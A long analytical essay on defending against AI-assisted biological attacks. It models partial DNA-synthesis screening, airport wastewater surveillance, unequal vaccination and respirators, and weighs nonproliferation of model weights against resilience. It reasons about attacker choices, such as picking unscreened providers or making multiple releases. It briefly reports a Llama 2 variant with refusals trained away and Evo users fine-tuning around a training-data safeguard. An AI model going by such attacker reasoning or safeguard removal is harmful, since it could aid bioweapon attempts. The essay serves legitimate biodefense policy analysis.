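A complete list of providers that screen does the most damage, because it shows an attacker that every unlisted provider does not. A partial list can still be worthwhile if it persuades more companies to screen. With no list and 50 percent of providers screening, the attacker has a 71 percent chance of success. If the prospect of certification raised that share to 80 percent, and only 80 of the 160 screening companies appeared on the list, the attacker's chance would fall to 57 percent.

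Public information already removes some of the ambiguity about which companies screen. The IGSC publishes its membership, and Beal and Alexanian cite a list of 19 organizations that publicly claimed to follow the American government's 2024 framework. IBBIS's map of the industry shows which companies have screening that outsiders can identify. Baum and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which chatbots suggested buying from companies outside the IGSC. A company that is not on any of these lists may still screen, so an attacker can't be sure that it doesn't, but his guess will be better than random.

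The new American policy for federally funded research creates the same difficulty. Grantees have to buy from certified suppliers, so thousands of laboratories need to know which suppliers are certified. IBBIS and SecureDNA already offer blind tests that providers either pass or fail. A provider could show its result privately to customers who ask, which would reveal less than a public list but would also bring the provider less publicity.

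IFP mentions three studies of how well providers screen that remain unpublished, partly to preserve ambiguity. Without the results, outsiders can't easily tell whether screening is improving, and a provider that screens badly faces less pressure from its customers. Beal and Alexanian complain about unverifiable claims of screening. Government inspectors could check providers in private, but only where a government has inspectors and the power to enter providers' facilities.

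### Foreign sellers and the American market

IFP prefers to combine high coverage with ambiguity through a national mandate. Where the law requires all providers to screen, an attacker has to assume that any of them might, even if some break the law. In countries without a mandate, voluntary screening by some companies leaves him unsure which ones screen.

But laws are public too, and an attacker can use them to tell roughly which makers screen. Suppose coverage reached 80 percent because every maker of gene-length DNA in the United States, the European Union and China screened, along with 20 of the 60 makers elsewhere. An attacker who ordered only from those 60 would face coverage of 33 percent, and on the same assumptions as before he would succeed 82 percent of the time instead of 44. To keep his success rate at 44 percent, 48 of the 60 would have to screen, which would bring worldwide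 coverage to 94 percent. So screening in countries outside the main markets matters much more than their share of the industry suggests.

A country with a large market can get foreign companies to follow its rules. Mehta and Hopkins argue that foreign providers will meet American standards to keep their American customers. IFP cites a German provider that began using a high-quality screening tool because its customers needed a supplier that would qualify them for American research grants. The effect can be stronger when countries recognize the same certificate. Mehta and Hopkins want American rules to follow the ISO standard, so that a provider needs to pass only one set of tests. They also want trade agreements to commit governments to accepting one another's certificates.

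Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's DNA orders, which is more than American customers buy. They give little support for this estimate, attributing it only to Casagrande. Their note explains how much American life-science research the government funds, but not how he arrived at one half. Casagrande also worked on IFP's model, so the estimate and the model do not independently confirm each other.

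Even if the estimate is right, it is a share of orders, not of providers. Under the assumptions above, an attacker who chose a provider the way ordinary customers do would still succeed 71 percent of the time, and one who deliberately chose a company with no American business might face no screening at all.

Such companies could become more common. Zakaria and colleagues fear a two-tier market, in which careful providers serve customers who require screening and cheaper ones serve the rest. A provider might also screen only the orders that American rules cover. The American Senate bill would apply to foreign companies that sell to American customers, so an attacker in the United States would have fewer legal sources. It would do much less to restrict an attacker who lived and ordered elsewhere. Fines and canceled licenses, which Beal and Alexanian consider necessary for the last few companies,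 would also do little to a business with no property or customers in the country that imposes them.

### Basic screening in more countries

Market pressure is weakest on small providers that sell only within their own region. For them, Zakaria and colleagues describe a spectrum of screening instead of a single standard. At the lower end, a provider makes basic checks of the sequence and the customer, keeps records, and names an employee to handle suspicious orders. Further up, it considers what a sequence does as well as what it resembles, takes part in tests that compare it with other providers, and looks for sequences redesigned with AI.

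The simplified model shows why even basic screening could be valuable. Suppose half of all providers catch 90 percent of dangerous orders and the other half don't screen. An attacker who chooses providers at random then has a 71 percent chance of eventually succeeding. If the providers that screen caught every dangerous order, his chance would fall only to 67 percent. If the other half instead adopted a basic check that caught 50 percent, it would fall to 46 percent.

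The difference is larger for an attacker who knows which companies are weak. He would still succeed every time even if the good half were perfect. The basic check would reduce his chance of success to 67 percent if the weak companies reported him often enough to keep d at one half. That assumption may be too optimistic for countries where companies have nowhere to send a report.

Screening is also only one of several safeguards. Zakaria and colleagues compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, where a danger gets through only if the holes in all the slices line up. An attacker who finds a provider that does not screen might still be refused an export license or be noticed by a research institution's safety committee.

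Having several safeguards helps less if the same countries lack more than one of them. Suppose, in a hypothetical group of 60 countries, each of three safeguards is missing in 30 percent. On average, one or two countries will lack all three if the gaps are unrelated (60 × 0.3³ is about 1.6), but 18 will if the gaps always occur together. IBBIS's work in more than 60 countries suggests that gaps in screening tend to occur together, because countries without a policy on DNA synthesis also tend to have providers without the means to screen.

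The spectrum is still a proposal, and Zakaria and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested it with case studies or pilot projects. They suggest trying it with a few providers in poorer countries, using public and private money, before any law requires it. Such trials could measure how many dangerous orders a basic check catches and how often a refusal leads to an investigation, which are two of the quantities that matter most here.

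## Do surveillance and countermeasures help when only some countries have them?

One careless provider can defeat screening, but gaps in surveillance and countermeasures usually do less damage. A gap in surveillance means people notice an outbreak later, and a gap in countermeasures mostly harms the people without them.

### How long a gap in surveillance delays the warning

Early in an outbreak, infections tend to double at regular intervals. Suppose a surveillance system raises the alarm once it has picked up k infections. A system that monitors everyone does so as soon as there are k infections. One that monitors only a fraction f of infections has to wait until there are k/f. If infections double every T days, the extra wait is

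T × log₂(1/f)

Each halving of f therefore costs one more doubling time. The table shows the result when infections double every five days.

| Share of infections monitored | Extra doubling times | Delay | Size of outbreak at detection, compared with full monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 days | 2 times |
| 25% | 2 | 10 days | 4 times |
| 10% | 3.3 | 17 days | 10 times |
| 4% | 4.6 | 23 days | 25 times |
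| 1% | 6.6 | 33 days | 100 times |

A system that monitors 10 percent of infections detects an outbreak only 17 days later than one that monitors all of them, but by then the outbreak is ten times as large. That growth can be decisive if health workers hope to trace every infected person. The delay matters less for a vaccine that takes many months to make.

CASPER, an American network that sequences wastewater, is an example of low coverage. According to *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States*, its data come from 27 sites in nine states, covering 13 million people. That is about 4 percent of the population, so the network would detect an outbreak spread evenly across the country a little over three weeks later than a complete network would. CASPER sequences whatever genetic material is in a sample instead of testing for particular viruses,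 so it could detect a virus that nobody was looking for.

The formula assumes that the outbreak is well mixed, meaning that the monitored share of infections, f, stays the same as the outbreak grows. If an outbreak starts in a remote area without monitoring, f is zero until somebody carries the infection to a monitored area. To estimate the delay in that case, researchers need a model of how people travel.

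### What 20 airports could detect

*Pandemic monitoring with global aircraft-based wastewater surveillance networks* (St-Onge, Davis and colleagues, 2025) simulates a network of 20 "sentinel" airports that test wastewater from arriving planes. The network includes the three busiest international airports in each of the World Health Organization's six regions, plus two more in South America and Oceania. The model divides the world into more than 3,200 areas connected by flights and commuting.

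The simulated pathogen resembled the COVID-19 virus. Each infected person infected two others on average, and infections doubled about every 3.4 days. The airports tested roughly half of arriving international flights, which gave them a 16 percent chance of detecting any one passenger with a detectable infection.

When an outbreak began with 20 infected people in Geneva, the network detected it after 14 days on average. When it began in Kalemie, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, detection took 67 days. Typical delays were 15 to 25 days for many places in Europe and around 100 days for parts of Central Africa.

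The 20 airports took only about 20 percent longer to detect outbreaks than a network of every international airport in the world, and doubling their number improved detection time by less than 10 percent. So this kind of surveillance needs the cooperation of at most 20 countries. Some of those airports can also detect outbreaks from countries that have no surveillance of their own. Among sites chosen to catch outbreaks starting in Africa, Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris ranked second because so many travelers from Africa pass through it.

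St-Onge and colleagues also simulated how soon the network would have detected Alpha, the COVID-19 variant that Britain reported on December 14, 2020. The median date of first detection was October 29 with a 16 percent chance of detecting each infected passenger, and November 13 with a 4 percent chance. Cutting the chance to a quarter delayed the median detection by 15 days. This is close to the two doubling times that the simple formula predicts, since Alpha infections in the simulation doubled roughly once a week.

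The network's main weakness is that it detects outbreaks late in poorly connected places, and its warning may come far too late for the country of origin. The 52 extra days for Kalemie are more than 15 doubling times, enough for an outbreak to grow more than 30,000-fold if nothing slowed it. In practice, local doctors would probably notice an outbreak that large before it was detected at any airport. The delay matters less for other countries, because only a few dozen infected people had typically traveled abroad by the time the network detected an outbreak, wherever it began.

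A slow-spreading pathogen also takes longer to detect. St-Onge and colleagues found that the number of doublings before detection, plus log₂ of the doubling time in days, stays roughly constant for a given place. If the network takes 30 days to detect a pathogen that doubles every 3.4 days, it takes about five months to detect one that doubles every 26 days. By then, though, the slower outbreak has doubled only about six times, compared with nine for the faster one, so there are fewer infections.

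These results come from a model of a virus that researchers know how to find in wastewater. The review *Aircraft and Airport Wastewater Surveillance for Public Health Preparedness* finds strong evidence that wastewater testing detects the COVID-19 virus but only limited evidence for other pathogens. The simulated airports also tested for a known virus. Finding an unknown one would require untargeted sequencing like CASPER's.

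Existing networks are still small. *A bilateral US-UK airplane wastewater monitoring pilot* describes the first known transatlantic trial, which ran for six months at one American and one British airport. The trial showed that the method was feasible but difficult to coordinate across borders. *SARS-CoV-2 Detection in International Travelers Through Wastewater-Based Epidemiology* reports monitoring of travelers' wastewater at Kigali's airport in Rwanda.

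Local laboratories can fill some of the gaps in airport surveillance. Before COVID-19, only seven African countries could sequence pathogens themselves, and the others had to send samples overseas. By 2025, that had risen to 39, according to *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era*. Central Africa, where the simulated airport network was slowest, still has significant gaps.

### Warnings that nobody acts on

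Early detection saves lives only if somebody responds. The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on January 30, 2020, but many governments in Europe and the Americas did little beyond restricting travel until March. If infections double every five days, waiting six weeks lets an outbreak grow about 300-fold. A surveillance system that monitored only 0.3 percent of infections would delay detection by a similar amount. For a government that usually hesitates this long, faster decisions would help more than a larger surveillance network.

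Governments have some reason to hesitate. Closing borders or schools is expensive, and a positive sample from one plane is weak evidence of an epidemic. The sample could come from an earlier flight if nobody cleaned the tank. St-Onge and colleagues left this possibility out of their model. In the Alpha simulation, the network needed about 20 detections to identify the source country accurately. It would probably have reached that number by December 5, more than five weeks after the median date of the first detection.

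A government can shorten this wait by deciding in advance what it will do after each kind of warning. Some measures are also cheap enough to start on weak evidence, such as testing more planes from the suspected region or moving respirators to hospitals.

### Protecting the user and protecting others

A countermeasure can protect the person who uses it, the people that person would otherwise have infected, or both. A drug that prevents death but does not reduce transmission helps only the patient, so if 40 percent of people had it, everyone else's risk would be unchanged. A vaccine that prevents infection also helps people who never receive it, because vaccinated people can't pass the disease on to them.

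How much it helps them depends on R₀, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak can't keep growing if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If a fraction v of the population has complete protection, the average falls to R₀ × (1 − v). It drops below one when v exceeds the herd immunity threshold:

1 − 1/R₀

With an R₀ of 3, the threshold is 67 percent. Coverage below the threshold is still useful. If a is the share of unprotected people who eventually become infected, then

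a = 1 − e^(−R₀(1 − v)a)

The table gives the results for an R₀ of 3. The calculation assumes that everyone mixes evenly and nobody changes their behavior, that protected people are a random part of the population and can neither catch nor spread the disease, and that their protection starts before the outbreak and lasts throughout.

| Share protected | Infections, as a share of the whole population | Risk to an unprotected person |
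|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | 94% |
| 20% | 70% | 88% |
| 40% | 44% | 73% |
| 60% | 13% | 31% |
| 67% | Almost none | Almost none |

Protecting 40 percent of people prevents infections in half the population. About three quarters of that benefit goes to the protected people, and the rest goes to the unprotected, whose risk of infection falls from 94 to 73 percent. The first people to get protection therefore benefit before everyone else has it. Each additional 20 points of coverage, up to 60 percent, prevents more infections than the last.

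But protection seldom spreads evenly. Suppose the protected 40 percent are the entire population of one group of countries, and nobody travels between those countries and the rest. Nobody in the protected countries is infected, the full 94 percent of people elsewhere are, and the worldwide figure is 56 percent instead of 44. The protected countries have more doses than they need, because 67 percent coverage would prevent an outbreak there. If they gave away the surplus, the other countries could protect 22 percent of their people, and worldwide infections would fall to about 41 percent.

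Real vaccines give incomplete protection that wears off, and people travel, so a country that kept only enough doses to reach the threshold would be taking a risk.

### How unequal vaccination worked in practice

The first year of COVID-19 vaccination is the best large test of a countermeasure that reached some countries much sooner than others. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* (Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2023) reports that by October 1, 2021, low-income countries had given 3.6 doses per 100 people, while high- and upper-middle-income countries had given more than 100.

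Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, modeled the epidemic in 185 countries and territories with and without vaccines. They estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year based on official death counts, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths. Excess deaths are those above the number expected in a normal year, including many COVID-19 deaths missing from official counts. Direct protection of vaccinated people accounted for 79 percent of the larger figure, and the rest came from reduced transmission and less crowded hospitals.

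Most of the benefit therefore went to the people who had the vaccine. Vaccines prevented 66 deaths per 10,000 people in high-income countries but only 2.7 in low-income ones, a 24-fold difference. Per dose, the difference was less than twofold (46 deaths prevented per 10,000 doses, compared with 26), so low-income countries benefited less mainly because they had fewer doses.

Watson and colleagues also estimated how many lives wider access to vaccines would have saved. COVAX, an international program for sharing vaccines, aimed to vaccinate 20 percent of the population in poorer countries by the end of 2021. If every country it served had reached that target, about 157,000 more people would have survived. If every country had met the World Health Organization's target of 40 percent, about 599,000 more would have survived, including 200,000 in low-income countries. That would have more than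 doubled the number of deaths vaccines prevented in low-income countries.

Even 599,000 is small compared with 19.8 million, so on these estimates vaccination achieved most of its benefit despite the missing countries. But the estimated benefit assumes that people would have behaved the same way if nobody had been vaccinated. Many rich countries relaxed their restrictions because people were vaccinated. Without vaccines, they would probably have kept more of them, and fewer people would have died than the model estimates.

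A later estimate is much lower. HealthDay (2025) reports that John Ioannidis of Stanford and colleagues estimate that vaccines prevented about 2.5 million deaths through October 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. That is roughly an eighth of Watson's larger figure, although it covers nearly four years instead of one. The two estimates differ too much for either to support precise comparisons with other defenses. But even at the low end of the range, vaccines saved more than a million lives while many countries had hardly any.

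Other researchers have found more harm from unequal access than Watson and colleagues did, partly because they considered larger changes. Gozzi and colleagues studied 20 low- and lower-middle-income countries. If these countries had vaccinated as fast as the United States, they would have avoided 54 to 94 percent of their COVID-19 deaths over the year to October 2021. If they had started on the same day as the United States but received no extra doses, they would have avoided 6 to 50 percent. An earlier start would have helped most in countries such as Morocco, which had plenty of doses but received them about two months later than the United States.

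Gozzi and colleagues assumed that the additional doses were not taken from other countries. *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) instead modeled redistributing the existing supply among 152 countries. Sharing doses equally from the start would have prevented 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021 and reduced deaths in low-income countries by 39 percent. But if people in rich countries had behaved as they actually did, infections there would have risen by about 43 percent and deaths by 22 percent.

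This is strong evidence that vaccination was not a weakest-link good. If it had been, rich countries would have gained by giving their doses to the least protected countries. Instead, they protected their own people better by keeping the doses, at least in the short run, and many more people died elsewhere.

### Respirators and clean indoor air

A respirator is a mask that seals against the face and filters the air the wearer breathes in. It protects the wearer against any airborne pathogen, whatever other countries do. American workplace safety regulators assume that a properly fitted N95, the most common type, cuts the airborne particles the wearer inhales by 90%.

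A standard model of airborne infection treats each inhaled particle as a separate small chance of infection. If a person without a respirator has a chance p of catching the disease in a certain room, someone who inhales a tenth as much has a chance of

1 − (1 − p)^0.1

The respirator lowers a 50 percent risk to about 7 percent. If exposure is heavy enough to make the unprotected risk 99 percent, the respirator lowers it only to 37 percent. Taking the respirator off also reduces protection. Someone who wears it for 80 percent of the exposure inhales 28 percent of the unprotected amount, so the 50 percent risk falls only to about 18 percent.

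Some respirators have a valve that releases unfiltered breath, so they protect the wearer much better than anyone nearby. Trials of masks in everyday life have had mixed results, partly because many participants wore them only some of the time. Respirators are therefore more dependable for hospital staff and other essential workers, who can train with them, than for a whole population over many months.

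Cleaning indoor air requires less of the people it protects. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light remove or disable airborne particles, and everyone in the room benefits, including visitors who have refused a vaccine. In a model where ventilation replaces a room's air twice an hour and filters add the equivalent of ten more replacements, the concentration of particles eventually falls to a sixth of its level without filters, and a 50 percent risk of infection falls to about 11 percent.

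A country can also gain a lot by combining several incomplete defenses. As an invented example, suppose that 60 percent of transmission happens in buildings where clean air would prevent 80 percent of it. Clean air would then lower an R₀ of 3 to 1.56, and the share of people who eventually become infected would fall from 94 to 62 percent. If a vaccine also gave 40 percent of people complete protection, each infected person would infect only 0.94 others on average, and the outbreak would die out, which neither measure could achieve alone.

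A country can install air-cleaning equipment and hand out respirators without anyone else's agreement, but it may need other countries to manufacture this equipment. In early 2020, many governments restricted mask exports just as demand soared. A country therefore has to stockpile respirators or be able to make its own. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend that the United States invest in the capacity to rapidly supply protective equipment, tests, drugs and prototype vaccines.

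### An attacker who chooses where and how to strike

A natural outbreak starts in a place determined by chance, while an attacker can look for the place with the worst surveillance, which in the airport simulation would be somewhere like Kalemie. But places with few international travelers are slow to export infections as well as slow to detect them. Diseases spread around the world faster from areas near busy airports, where detection is also fastest, so an attacker can't easily get both rapid spread and late detection from the same location.

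An attacker could release the pathogen in many places at once. With 32 releases of the same size, the outbreak would start five doublings ahead of one that began with a single release, or 25 days ahead if infections double every five days. Surveillance would also detect it sooner, because there would be more infections to find. The larger effect would be on containment. If health workers had a 90 percent chance of stopping each local outbreak, they would have only about a 3 percent chance of stopping all 32 (0.9³²). Local containment is thus a weakest-link good, meaning that it fails if any one outbreak escapes. Vaccines, respirators and clean air are less vulnerable to multiple releases, because they still reduce harm after containment has failed.

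An attacker might also choose an agent that existing vaccines don't cover, or one that doesn't spread through the air. Respirators and air cleaning help with an unfamiliar airborne pathogen but do little against one that spreads through food, water or insects. But a novice who depends on an AI model can choose only among the agents he is able to make, and a more capable model might give him more options.

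Sherwood-Randall and colleagues accept that attackers have the advantage in biology and doubt that the usual forms of deterrence will be enough. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, which is hard to carry out when nobody knows who the attacker is. Deterrence by denial tries to keep the attacker from getting the weapon or achieving his aim with it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose "deterrence by resilience", in which a country becomes so good at limiting damage and recovering that attackers expect to gain little. They support international rules for AI-enabled biotechnology but are skeptical that these will work, so their strategy puts more weight on what the United States can do at home.

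This could discourage a government that wants to weaken a rival, since an attack that causes little disruption would not be worth the risk of discovery. It is less likely to discourage someone who wants to kill people and would count a few thousand deaths as a success. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say their recommendations would reduce attackers' confidence, but they offer no test of this. A resilient country might also divert an attacker to a less prepared one, as publicly advertised car trackers diverted some thieves in Mexico to other states. If the disease is contagious, it may still reach the resilient country later.

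Resilience is useful even if it fails to deter an attack, because the same preparations reduce the number of deaths and also help in natural outbreaks.

### The countries that go without

Poor countries suffer most of the harm from incomplete coverage. A network of sentinel airports would warn some of them last. In 2021, they had few vaccines and less money than rich countries to make up for the shortage in other ways. Nearly half of the countries that Gozzi and colleagues studied would have had to cut transmission by at least 40 percent for four months to prevent as many deaths as American vaccination rates would have. That would probably have required severe restrictions on daily life.

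Defenders of biodefense can answer this by pointing out that help for the poorest countries begins to work immediately. Vaccination saves lives with each additional dose, whereas the final benefit of smallpox eradication had to wait for the last country. Meeting COVAX's modest target of 20 percent vaccination coverage would have increased the number of deaths that vaccines prevented in low-income countries by 45 percent. The worldwide total of lives saved doesn't answer the objection, because most of those lives were in richer countries.

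Rich countries can also protect their most vulnerable people before sharing vaccines. In simulations by Moore and colleagues, much of the benefit of sharing remained if rich countries first offered vaccines to everyone over 65. Waiting until they had offered them to everyone over 40 was far less effective, because by then the virus had infected many people in poorer countries.

### Imported cases and new variants

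Even a well-protected country is exposed to outbreaks elsewhere, because travelers keep bringing the disease in. The harm they do depends on whether the country is above the herd immunity threshold. Suppose R₀ is 3 and 80 percent of people have complete protection. Each infected person then infects 0.6 others on average, so an imported case leads to 2.5 cases on average, including the traveler (1/(1 − 0.6)). A thousand imported cases would cause about 1,500 more, but not an epidemic. At 60 percent coverage, each infected person infects 1.2 others on average, so a single traveler could start an epidemic.

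Border controls can delay the first imported cases. By the same formula as for surveillance, stopping 90 percent of infected travelers gains about 17 days if infections abroad double every five days. The delay is useful if the country uses it to distribute respirators or vaccines, but it does not by itself make anyone immune.

New variants are a more serious threat because they can weaken protection that a country already has. A variant with an R₀ of 6 would raise the herd immunity threshold from 67 to 83 percent, so a country with 80 percent coverage would no longer be safe from an epidemic, even if the vaccine worked as well as before. A variant that partly evaded the vaccine would raise the required coverage further.

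Widespread infection abroad gives a virus more opportunities to mutate. Moore and colleagues modeled this and found that vaccine sharing could have greatly reduced the problem if rich countries had also relaxed their restrictions more slowly. Worldwide deaths by the end of 2021 would have fallen from 133 to 84 per 100,000 people. But this result relies heavily on an assumed link between how many people are infected and when more contagious variants appear. In the model, the Delta variant does not arise until about 35 percent of the world's people have been infected. Real variants are much less predictable, so the exact size of the reduction deserves little confidence.

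The possibility of new variants is still a good reason for rich countries to help control outbreaks abroad, but their own defenses remain useful in the meantime. COVID-19 vaccines still prevented many deaths after Delta appeared, and a respirator filters a new variant as well as the old one.

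## Which strategy gains more from the next unit of effort?

The best-known writers on each side support some of the other side's proposals. They disagree mainly about how long anyone can keep a dangerous AI ability away from attackers, and therefore about where the next dollar or month of political attention should go.

### Nonproliferation, adaptation and resilience

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make a detailed case for nonproliferation, by which they mean keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states. Weight security is one part of their plan, which also includes tracking advanced AI chips to stop smuggling and building safeguards into the models that companies offer to the public. They want countries to agree to ban publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

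Their main reason is that biology favors the attacker. A pathogen keeps copying itself while scientists look for a treatment, and many viruses still have no cure. But they concede that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution". It gives governments time to stockpile protective equipment and make society harder to damage.

Toner accepts that terrorists will try to use AI and that one attack could be catastrophic, but she thinks an indefinite effort to keep the technology from them would fail. She would use the adaptation buffer, the months before an ability becomes widely available, to expand DNA screening, disease monitoring, drug development and stocks of protective equipment. This list is a sketch, as she is not a biosecurity specialist. Defenders can gain time by delaying a model's spread and by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Toner admits that very fast AI progress could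 defeat her approach. She also reports that many people who call for nonproliferation say, when pressed, that they want a delay of only a year or two, which is close to her own view.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more skeptical of delay. In their May 2026 Knight Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that restrictions can gain a few months at most, so the urgent task is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They call nonproliferation "brittle" because a single breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could undo it. To maintain it, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and license new releases, which would give officials lasting control over research. The essay defends a position they took earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*. They grant, however, that restricting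 access might help in the short run, that resilience needs action from many more parties, and that the American government has done this kind of work badly.

Much of their evidence comes from computer security. Tools that find software flaws faster than any person have been free for years, and defenders used them to fix their own systems. The comparison with biology is weak here, because a software company can send a repair to millions of machines overnight, while a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to each person. Feldman and Feldman (2025), in *The U.S. Cannot Prevent Every AI Biothreat*, also favor resilience but admit that "defense is behind". Most AI-designed candidate treatments fail to bind to their target, are unsafe for people or can't be manufactured. Feldman and Feldman want the United States to be able to design a treatment in days and manufacture it in weeks, but say that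 the country has no standing capacity to mass-produce such treatments.

Advocates of resilience also disagree about screening. Kapoor and Narayanan's proposals include better screening of DNA orders. Feldman and Feldman group it with the access controls they consider inadequate, because a provider can't tell whether the gene for a completely new protein is harmful. Someone could therefore agree with both essays that resilience matters most and still not know whether to fund screening.

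Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, had already combined delay with defense in his 2022 paper *Delay, Detect, Defend*. He proposed delaying attacks through measures such as DNA screening and a ban on experiments to identify new pandemic viruses. He also proposed sequencing that can detect unfamiliar pathogens, and emphasized protective equipment and germicidal light for defense. The plan did not yet cover model weights, but he and his colleagues addressed them in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), which compared Meta's open-weight Llama 2 with a version whose refusals had been trained away. They were especially worried about biology because defenses there lag behind attacks.

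Most of the objections to nonproliferation do not apply to weight security. Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on harm that has not happened yet, restricts people other than the culprits, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A developer that locks down its own servers restricts nobody else's research. A law requiring DNA companies to screen would fit their description better, since it would burden companies that have attacked nobody, to prevent a kind of attack with no known precedent. However, open-weight models, which they also discuss, still limit how long the benefit of weight security lasts.

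### Months of delay and years of building

| Process | How long it takes, or when it should happen |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models match a new frontier model | About four to seven months, judging by general ability |
| The American screening policy for federally funded research takes full effect | October 2027 |
| The European Union adopts its Biotech Act | Expected in 2027 |
| More than 80 percent of DNA companies screen | 2030, IFP's target |
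| Countermeasures reach whole populations | Years |

IFP allows until the end of 2030 for screening, which is four years from December 2026, so a six-month delay covers only an eighth of that time. Countermeasures may take longer. IFP calls the COVID-19 vaccine rollout the fastest in history but notes that low-income countries still waited more than two years for adequate coverage.

How much a delay helps depends on when governments start building defenses. Suppose a defense takes 24 months to build. If governments start when a frontier developer first reports a dangerous ability, and anyone can download that ability six months later, people are exposed for 18 months. If the delay is 12 months instead, they are exposed for 12. But if governments start only once anyone can download the ability, the exposure lasts 24 months, and a longer delay only postpones it.

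Delaying a danger helps even if no one prepares for it, because people are safer in the meantime and medicine may improve for other reasons. But the larger benefit comes only if someone uses the warning time to prepare. Securing model weights helps preserve that time by keeping thieves from getting dangerous models early.

The record so far is discouraging. Toner concluded from OpenAI's February 2025 warning that the buffer for helping novices make known pathogens had already begun. If biological ability roughly follows general ability, that buffer ended about 11 months later, when Moonshot published a model slightly ahead of OpenAI's finished o3. Almost a year after that, no major jurisdiction had a law in force requiring all providers to screen.

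Policy can move slowly even after a government has decided to act. In May 2025, a US executive order required the White House science office to revise or replace the 2024 screening framework, IFP reports. The replacement came 18 months later and takes full effect in October 2027, 29 months after the order. Those 29 months are about four times the longer estimate of the open-weight lag, and the policy covers only federally funded research.

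This is a problem for Toner's argument, since nearly a year of warning produced few new defenses. It doesn't help the case for nonproliferation either, because governments that did little with 11 months might also do little with 20. The ban proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang may also be too late. OpenAI's o3 matched a group of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in April 2025, so if open-weight models have kept pace in biology as they have generally, developers have already published models that the ban would forbid.

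The buffers do add up in one respect. Screening built in response to one model still works against users of the next. And as long as developers keep their newest weights secure, an attacker who relies on downloads stays some months behind the frontier. If defenses were ready at the end of 2030, they would be in place before he could download a model with the abilities that reached the frontier in the last few months of that year.

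### Authority, failure and other dangers

| | Weight security | Synthesis screening | Surveillance and countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | Each developer, on its own systems | Each provider; legislators can compel the rest | Health agencies, hospitals, building owners and the public |
| Time to effect | Weeks for simple measures, years for the highest level | Weeks at one provider, years across the industry | Days for stored respirators, months or years for vaccines |
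| Cost of one failure | A thief has the model permanently | One buyer has hazardous DNA | A later warning, or more infections among unprotected people |
| Does the gain last? | Until an open-weight model catches up | Yes, with updates and enforcement | Yes, but supplies expire and pathogens change |
| Other dangers reduced | Cyberattacks and other misuse of stolen models | Misuse of synthetic DNA without AI | Natural pandemics and laboratory accidents |

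The clearest advantage of weight security is that fewer parties have to agree to it. A developer can cut the number of employees who can copy its weights without asking anyone outside the company. Government action is simpler too. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that an American president can act alone to impose some restrictions on AI companies, for example through the Defense Production Act, while resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies. Even within the United States, the 2022 biodefense strategy divides its goals among 15 federal agencies with overlapping powers (Nabi, 2026, *Biodefense Blind Spot*), and other countries must act too.

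The harm from a failure is harder to compare, because the failures occur at different stages of an attack. Someone who uses a stolen model still has to obtain materials and equipment, and do laboratory work that written instructions may not fully convey. An attacker who obtains hazardous DNA is closer to a weapon. But one thief can publish a model's weights for thousands of people to use, while a DNA provider that fails to catch one dangerous order has supplied one customer. Which failure is worse depends on how many people would misuse a published model, and on how soon they could have downloaded a similar one anyway.

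Screening stays useful longer than a lead over open-weight models, but it has to be updated. Nabi describes a 2025 study in which researchers used AI to produce 76,000 redesigned versions of 72 harmful proteins, such as ricin. Several screening programs missed many of them, but updated programs caught 97 percent. According to IFP, a few harmless proteins redesigned in the same way did not reliably keep their function in laboratory tests, so an attacker who disguises a sequence may also stop the protein from working. IFP considers disguised sequences a problem for later, both for this reason and because an attacker today can simply order from a company that doesn't screen.

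Each strategy also reduces dangers that the other does not. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry that terrorists could use AI to attack power grids and water systems, many of which run software that nobody has updated for years. Securing model weights makes such attacks harder, at least for a while, but respirators don't help against them. Weight security can also keep a frontier model from a rival government. Toner explicitly excludes goals like this from her argument, which concern the most advanced systems at a given time rather than a fixed ability. Someone who rejects nonproliferation as a defense against terrorists could therefore still want strong weight security.

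Surveillance and countermeasures also protect people from natural pandemics, which will occur whether or not AI makes attacks easier. Screening DNA orders does not, but it does help against an attacker who uses no AI, or who uses a specialized biological model instead of a chatbot. Developers have published the weights of several such models, including Evo 2, which can design genomes, so security at Anthropic or OpenAI does not affect them. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data as a precaution, but CSIS reports that users of the first Evo model got around a similar precaution by training it further on the missing data.

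Nabi disputes that the same defenses work equally well against natural outbreaks and attacks. American surveillance mainly checks patient samples for variants of known pathogens, and he argues that it would miss a designed pathogen with an unfamiliar genetic sequence. An attacker could also design a pathogen to resist the drugs in a government's stockpile. Nabi wants more money for monitoring DNA orders and tracing attacks to their source, neither of which a natural outbreak requires.

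His objection is stronger against some defenses than others. Respirators and air filters capture particles whatever their genetic sequence. Untargeted sequencing of wastewater does not depend on a list of known pathogens, though analysts still have to recognize an unfamiliar sequence as dangerous. Nabi also cites the US National Academies, which concluded in a March 2025 report that AI tools could not yet design a self-replicating pathogen from scratch. A novice with a chatbot would more likely try to make a known virus, which existing surveillance has a reasonable chance of recognizing.

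### What forecasters expect from both together

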